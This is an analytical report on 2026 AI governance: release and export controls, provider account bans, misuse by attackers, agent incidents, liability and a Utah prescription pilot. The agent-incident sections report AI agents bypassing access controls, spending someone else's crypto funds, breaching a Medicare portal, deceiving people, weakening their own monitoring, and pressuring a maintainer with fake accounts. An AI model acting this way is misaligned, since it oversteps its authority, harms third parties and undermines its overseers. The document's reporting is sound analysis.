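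Conner's greatest worry is favouritism. Officials help choose the partners who get a model early, so they could in theory admit the Republican National Committee before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's go ahead, perhaps because the president's family had invested in the competitor. Conner has no evidence that either has happened. But he points out that the administration was already in a fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a "supply chain risk" in February after a quarrel over the terms for military use of its models.

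Some people who usually want less regulation agree with him. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than President Biden's. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would move oversight to a civilian agency.

The administration denies that it licenses anything. After reports in July that it had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided on releases (*Scoop*, 2026). The official relied on the clause about licensing in Trump's order. The order classified the test and the threshold. The framework was not classified, but *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes another statement to Axios that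 this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". There is a reasonable case for hiding at least the threshold, because a developer who knew it could train a model to score just below it, and a hostile government would learn what American officials can measure.

The national security case rests on what the models can do. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stressed that they can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with very little human input. American prosecutors can do little to a foreign intelligence service after it has used such a model, so the government can act effectively only before the service gets access. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt much of Commerce's legal theory, but they accept that its fear of diversion to foreign military intelligence had a factual basis in the public record.

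Supporters can also say that Commerce acted in days, while Congress had not agreed on a law, and that it used the power briefly. It narrowed the controls after two weeks and withdrew them after 18 days, once Anthropic had improved its safeguards. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass, quoted by Fortune (2026), presented those two weeks as diligent work to protect national security and American leadership in AI. The critics do not reject the power itself. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

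The supporters make a good case for an emergency power but a poor one for using it this way. They also cannot claim that no permission was required, because when Lutnick withdrew the controls, he announced that "a license is no longer required" for exporting the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Two AI models were therefore subject to licensing in the ordinary sense from 12 to 30 June. The evidence since July is thinner because the public has neither the framework nor a list of the models that went through it.

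Secretary Hoover also relied largely on companies' cooperation to regulate radio, until Zenith defied him and a judge found that he lacked the authority to regulate it that way. Anthropic, by contrast, obeyed the June letter while disputing it. The letter's quick withdrawal probably left a court little to decide in Legion LegalTech's suit, so Commerce could use the same legal theory again without a judge having tested it. Conner wants Congress to replace that theory with a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

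### What the restrictions achieved

Anthropic's own restriction in April lasted much longer than any the government imposed.

| Model | Who restricted it | Period | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April to 9 June, when Fable 5 came out | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more |
| Fable 5 | Commerce | 12 June to 1 July | No customers |
| Mythos 5 | Commerce | 12 to 26 June | No customers |
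| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 26 June to 9 July | About 20 companies |

Defenders used the restricted release in April and May to find many flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

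Repairs were slower when the finder did not own the code. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers, and the model flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities as serious. Human experts checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May, the company had reported 530 serious bugs to the projects, which had patched 75 (14%). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. More patches were on the way, since most reports were recent, but a head start of a few weeks helps a browser maker with paid engineers far more than a volunteer with a long backlog.

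The government's restrictions are harder to defend on their results. They led to a better classifier, and Anthropic began drafting a shared scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which might help other companies avoid a similar shutdown. But if Anthropic's tests are right, anyone could have got the hacking help that caused the alarm from older models that stayed on sale throughout. Meanwhile, Fable's users lost it for 19 days, and Glasswing partners, whom the policy was meant to help, lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. The controls may have denied foreign hackers a chance to find a more serious bypass in that time, though nobody had reported one.

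On 2 June Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of the Mythos class within six to twelve months. OpenAI came close in less than a month. On 26 June it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, Sol found bugs but did not complete a working attack on its own, so it did not fully match an expert attacker.

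Sol became available to the public, with safeguards, 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Researchers who find a software flaw usually give its owner 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. The Glasswing partners had thousands of flaws to fix, and their head start over the public was about as long as the industry normally allows for fixing one.

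## Use rules against AI misuse and AI agents

Once a model like Sol is on sale to the public, its developer writes the first rules on how people may use it. The usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit hacking, fraud and many other things that are already crimes. To enforce these policies, the companies can scan customers' requests and close accounts without going to court.

### Accounts that a provider closes

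Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is nearly eight times the number it reported for the previous six months.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |

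These totals are a poor measure of how much misuse there was. Anthropic bans accounts for any breach of its terms, including use from a country where it does not offer its service, and does not break the totals down by reason. One person can also open many accounts. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled, so Anthropic probably made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, although it still reversed fewer than four bans in every thousand. About 96% of banned users did not appeal, and some of them may have opened another account instead.

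Even with those caveats, a provider can act on a scale that the FCC never could with CB radio.

Enforcement is easiest when the material is illegal regardless of the user's purpose. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from hash matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known images. This method can't distinguish legitimate from malicious requests to look for weaknesses in a computer network, because the network's own security staff and a thief might word them identically. The provider has to infer the purpose from the account's other activity.

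Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, covering only the cases with enough detail to analyse. Anthropic found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, when they were already inside a victim's network.

### What a provider cannot see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage group that used Claude throughout its work and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group had copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa before Anthropic cut off its access. Supporters of rules on models object to punishing users because a ban prevents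 further theft but does not undo the theft that led to it.

In another case, the provider could have been wrong about who was using an account. Criminals who had broken into several companies also stole a victim's API key, the secret code that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. They used the key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To Anthropic, the requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate business, and closing the account would penalise the company whose key was stolen.

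Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work, because only selected partners had access to Mythos and the public had access to Fable for about two months of the period.

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, but the company sees only part of what such groups do. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that attackers may use different companies' models at different points in one operation. Each provider then sees only a few requests, which may look harmless by themselves.

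This happened in October 2026, when OpenAI banned accounts connected to a Russian influence campaign in Latin America. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the operators hid their location with VPNs. They ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know who they worked for. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see its models producing the propaganda. Writing reports for a boss is a very ordinary use of a chatbot, and it became a reason for a ban only because OpenAI knew about the wider campaign.

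### Copies beyond a provider's reach

A banned user can switch to an open-weight model, which has no account to close. Judging by Moonshot's Kimi K3, open-weight models trail the frontier by about half a year or a little less. For some tasks the gap may not matter, since in Anthropic's tests an earlier Moonshot model found the same flaws as Fable 5. A provider's ban therefore keeps a determined attacker from a given ability for some months at most, unless the provider's models stay well ahead.

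Attackers were already using these alternatives in the autumn. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's explanation is that attackers take software that security testers wrote to automate break-ins, and run it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. One such program was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. A reseller's customers never deal with the provider, so a provider that closes the reseller's account still does not know who they are.

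According to the NCSC, the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and the tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency wrote that following good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

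This is a strong argument for protecting the target, but it has two limits. The NCSC described the attacks as noisy, meaning easy to detect, and the attacks an agency knows about are bound to be mostly noisy ones. Organisations have also had the same advice for years without following it. Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, had said the danger came from vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

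The agency sounded less calm a week later, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, without any flaw having been planted in it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours. If open models keep trailing by about six months, attackers could have similar abilities by mid-2027, with no provider to refuse their requests. Good practice will still help, but November's estimate that it would stop nearly everything may not hold.

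Hacking laws apply to all these attackers, whatever model they use, but the attackers are hard to catch. Many work from countries that will not extradite them, and a model running on an attacker's own computer leaves no company records for police to request.

### Harm that no user intended

Rules on use assume that someone chose the use. In most of the agent incidents of 2026, the people involved wanted something lawful.

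By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents broke instructions or did things their developers would not have allowed. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found many of them months later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent assigned to research public statistics. When a government website refused its request, the agent bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning repeatedly raised the question of whether this was ethical. In June, another agent found the credentials for someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to finish a test. Its written reasoning concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

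The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that training may have encouraged this sort of behaviour. Developers often use a second program to grade an agent's work, and if the grader misses a cheat, it rewards the cheat and makes it more likely next time. In the hospital case, OpenAI's automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and it now monitors all of that activity for misbehaviour.

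The case that caused the most political trouble was in Australia. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. Coker dates the breach to June, but according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 July. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed. He was angrier that Australians did not learn of the breach until late September. The government may have caused some of that delay, since emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) revealed delays in Canberra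 too.

Outsiders found some incidents before OpenAI did. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, reported in September that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. It also found agents misusing other federal and state sites, but could not clearly attribute all of that activity to OpenAI (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Anthropic found three incidents by scanning 141,000 test transcripts, but later admitted that it had missed a fourth (IT Pro, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

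*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. The agent did not effectively disable its monitors or erase the evidence in any of the listed cases, so careful monitoring might have caught more incidents. That may be changing. ABC News reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that OpenAI agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

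### The test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute caused an incident in July 2026 while testing what Claude Mythos 5 could do. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left the agent connected to the open internet, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off for the test. The institute reported that no harm resulted. *Cyber roundup*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, notes that the institute credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage.

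The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model behaved this way. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it reported that telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. The failure was therefore not simply due to ignorance of the rule or the facts. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

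A rule based on a person's purpose would cover almost none of these cases, because the institute's staff wanted to protect the public by measuring a model's abilities, and OpenAI's researchers wanted better statistics agents. Hacking laws generally require that a person meant to get into a system without permission, and a court cannot try an agent. Prosecutors could use such laws against someone who set an agent loose knowing that it would break in, or who saw it breaking in and let it continue. That would be rare, and knowledge is hard to prove when months passed before OpenAI noticed most of its incidents.

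A rule on what the organisation does with its agents would have worked better. Both the institute and OpenAI let agents that were good at hacking reach the live internet, and both could have prevented that. Such a rule would still regulate conduct, and it would bind the laboratory whatever the agent was for. But it depends on knowing which models are good at hacking, so it needs the same capability tests that rules on models need.

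### What liability could add

In most legal systems, someone who causes harm by failing to take reasonable precautions is civilly liable for it, even if he meant no harm. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 million of damage to outsiders. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a company that would have to pay for the damage has reason to spend up to that amount on preventing it. If victims can trace only one such incident in ten to its source, the company expects to pay only $10,000 a year and has reason to spend no more than that on prevention. Transluce's difficulty in attributing agent activity suggests this is a real problem.

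Records would help establish who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of incidents into the system itself, such as its training data; its context, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page; and the agent's errors of understanding, such as misreading a request. Investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used to tell these causes apart, so the paper recommends that developers and deployers keep these records and provide them on request. The same records would let a court divide the blame between a developer who trained a reckless agent and a deployer who gave it too much access.

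Making deployers liable would have helped little in two of the 2026 cases. The Medicare breach apparently did little financial damage, so a claim for compensation would not have been worth much. A duty to notify a system's owner promptly would have better addressed Albanese's main complaint. In the other case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole business databases without their consent after its public release, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Those users were the deployers and had already borne the loss, so making them liable would add nothing. Only a claim against OpenAI could shift the loss, and OpenAI's earlier warning about the risk would probably help it defend such a claim.

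### Firms that regulators can find

Existing law has worked best against companies that regulators can locate and that have something to lose. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order made final in early 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000, had to notify past subscribers and may not claim that its service performs like a human lawyer without evidence. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged that it had failed to check whether its automated lending decisions disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. She relied on ordinary consumer protection and fair lending laws, as Perault recommends.

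In the best-known American deepfake case, a political consultant named Steve Kramer arranged automated calls in January 2024 in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The FCC fined him $6 million, mainly for faking the number that appeared on people's phones, which was illegal long before deepfakes. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and he said he would not pay the fine. The FCC has to rely on the Justice Department to collect fines, as it did with CB users. It did get money from Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, which depends on the FCC's goodwill and paid $1 million to settle.

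In 2024 the FTC obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce product reviews, on the ground that the service gave its users the means to deceive shoppers. Two commissioners objected that a tool is not illegal just because somebody could use it for fraud, and in December 2025, under new leadership, the commission set the order aside. For now, American enforcement follows Perault's approach of pursuing the deceiver, which for fake reviews means finding thousands of anonymous sellers.

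Professional rules also apply to people who are easy to find, since lawyers must sign what they file in court. Since 2023, judges have punished lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot made up, at first mostly with small fines. In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar because fines and embarrassment were evidently not deterring others. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of such filings, which grew by 35 cases in one week of 2026. Opposing lawyers and judges check citations, so offenders are much more likely to be caught than CB users were. The number of cases is still rising, probably because more lawyers use AI each month and most offenders are careless rather than dishonest. Punishment is less effective at preventing carelessness than at preventing fraud.

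### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

Utah has tried approving a use before it starts. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The state had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

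Nolla's system may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician must approve each prescription before it takes effect for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Oversight loosens as evidence builds up, whereas a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act will face the same duties from its first day on sale onward.

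The pilot is two months old, so it is too early to know whether patients do as well as they would with a doctor. Its design suits the product because the task is narrow, the state knows who runs the pilot and can stop it, and a wrong cream seldom does lasting damage. The same design would be much less reliable for a medicine with rare but serious side effects. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500, in which case the closest supervision would end before anyone had seen it.

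Utah's conditions also bind only companies that ask for permission to prescribe. If someone asks a general-purpose chatbot what to put on his skin and buys an over-the-counter cream, no physician reviews the advice. Regulators could not practically require a review, because the chatbot's developer sells no medical service and the same model answers questions on many other subjects.
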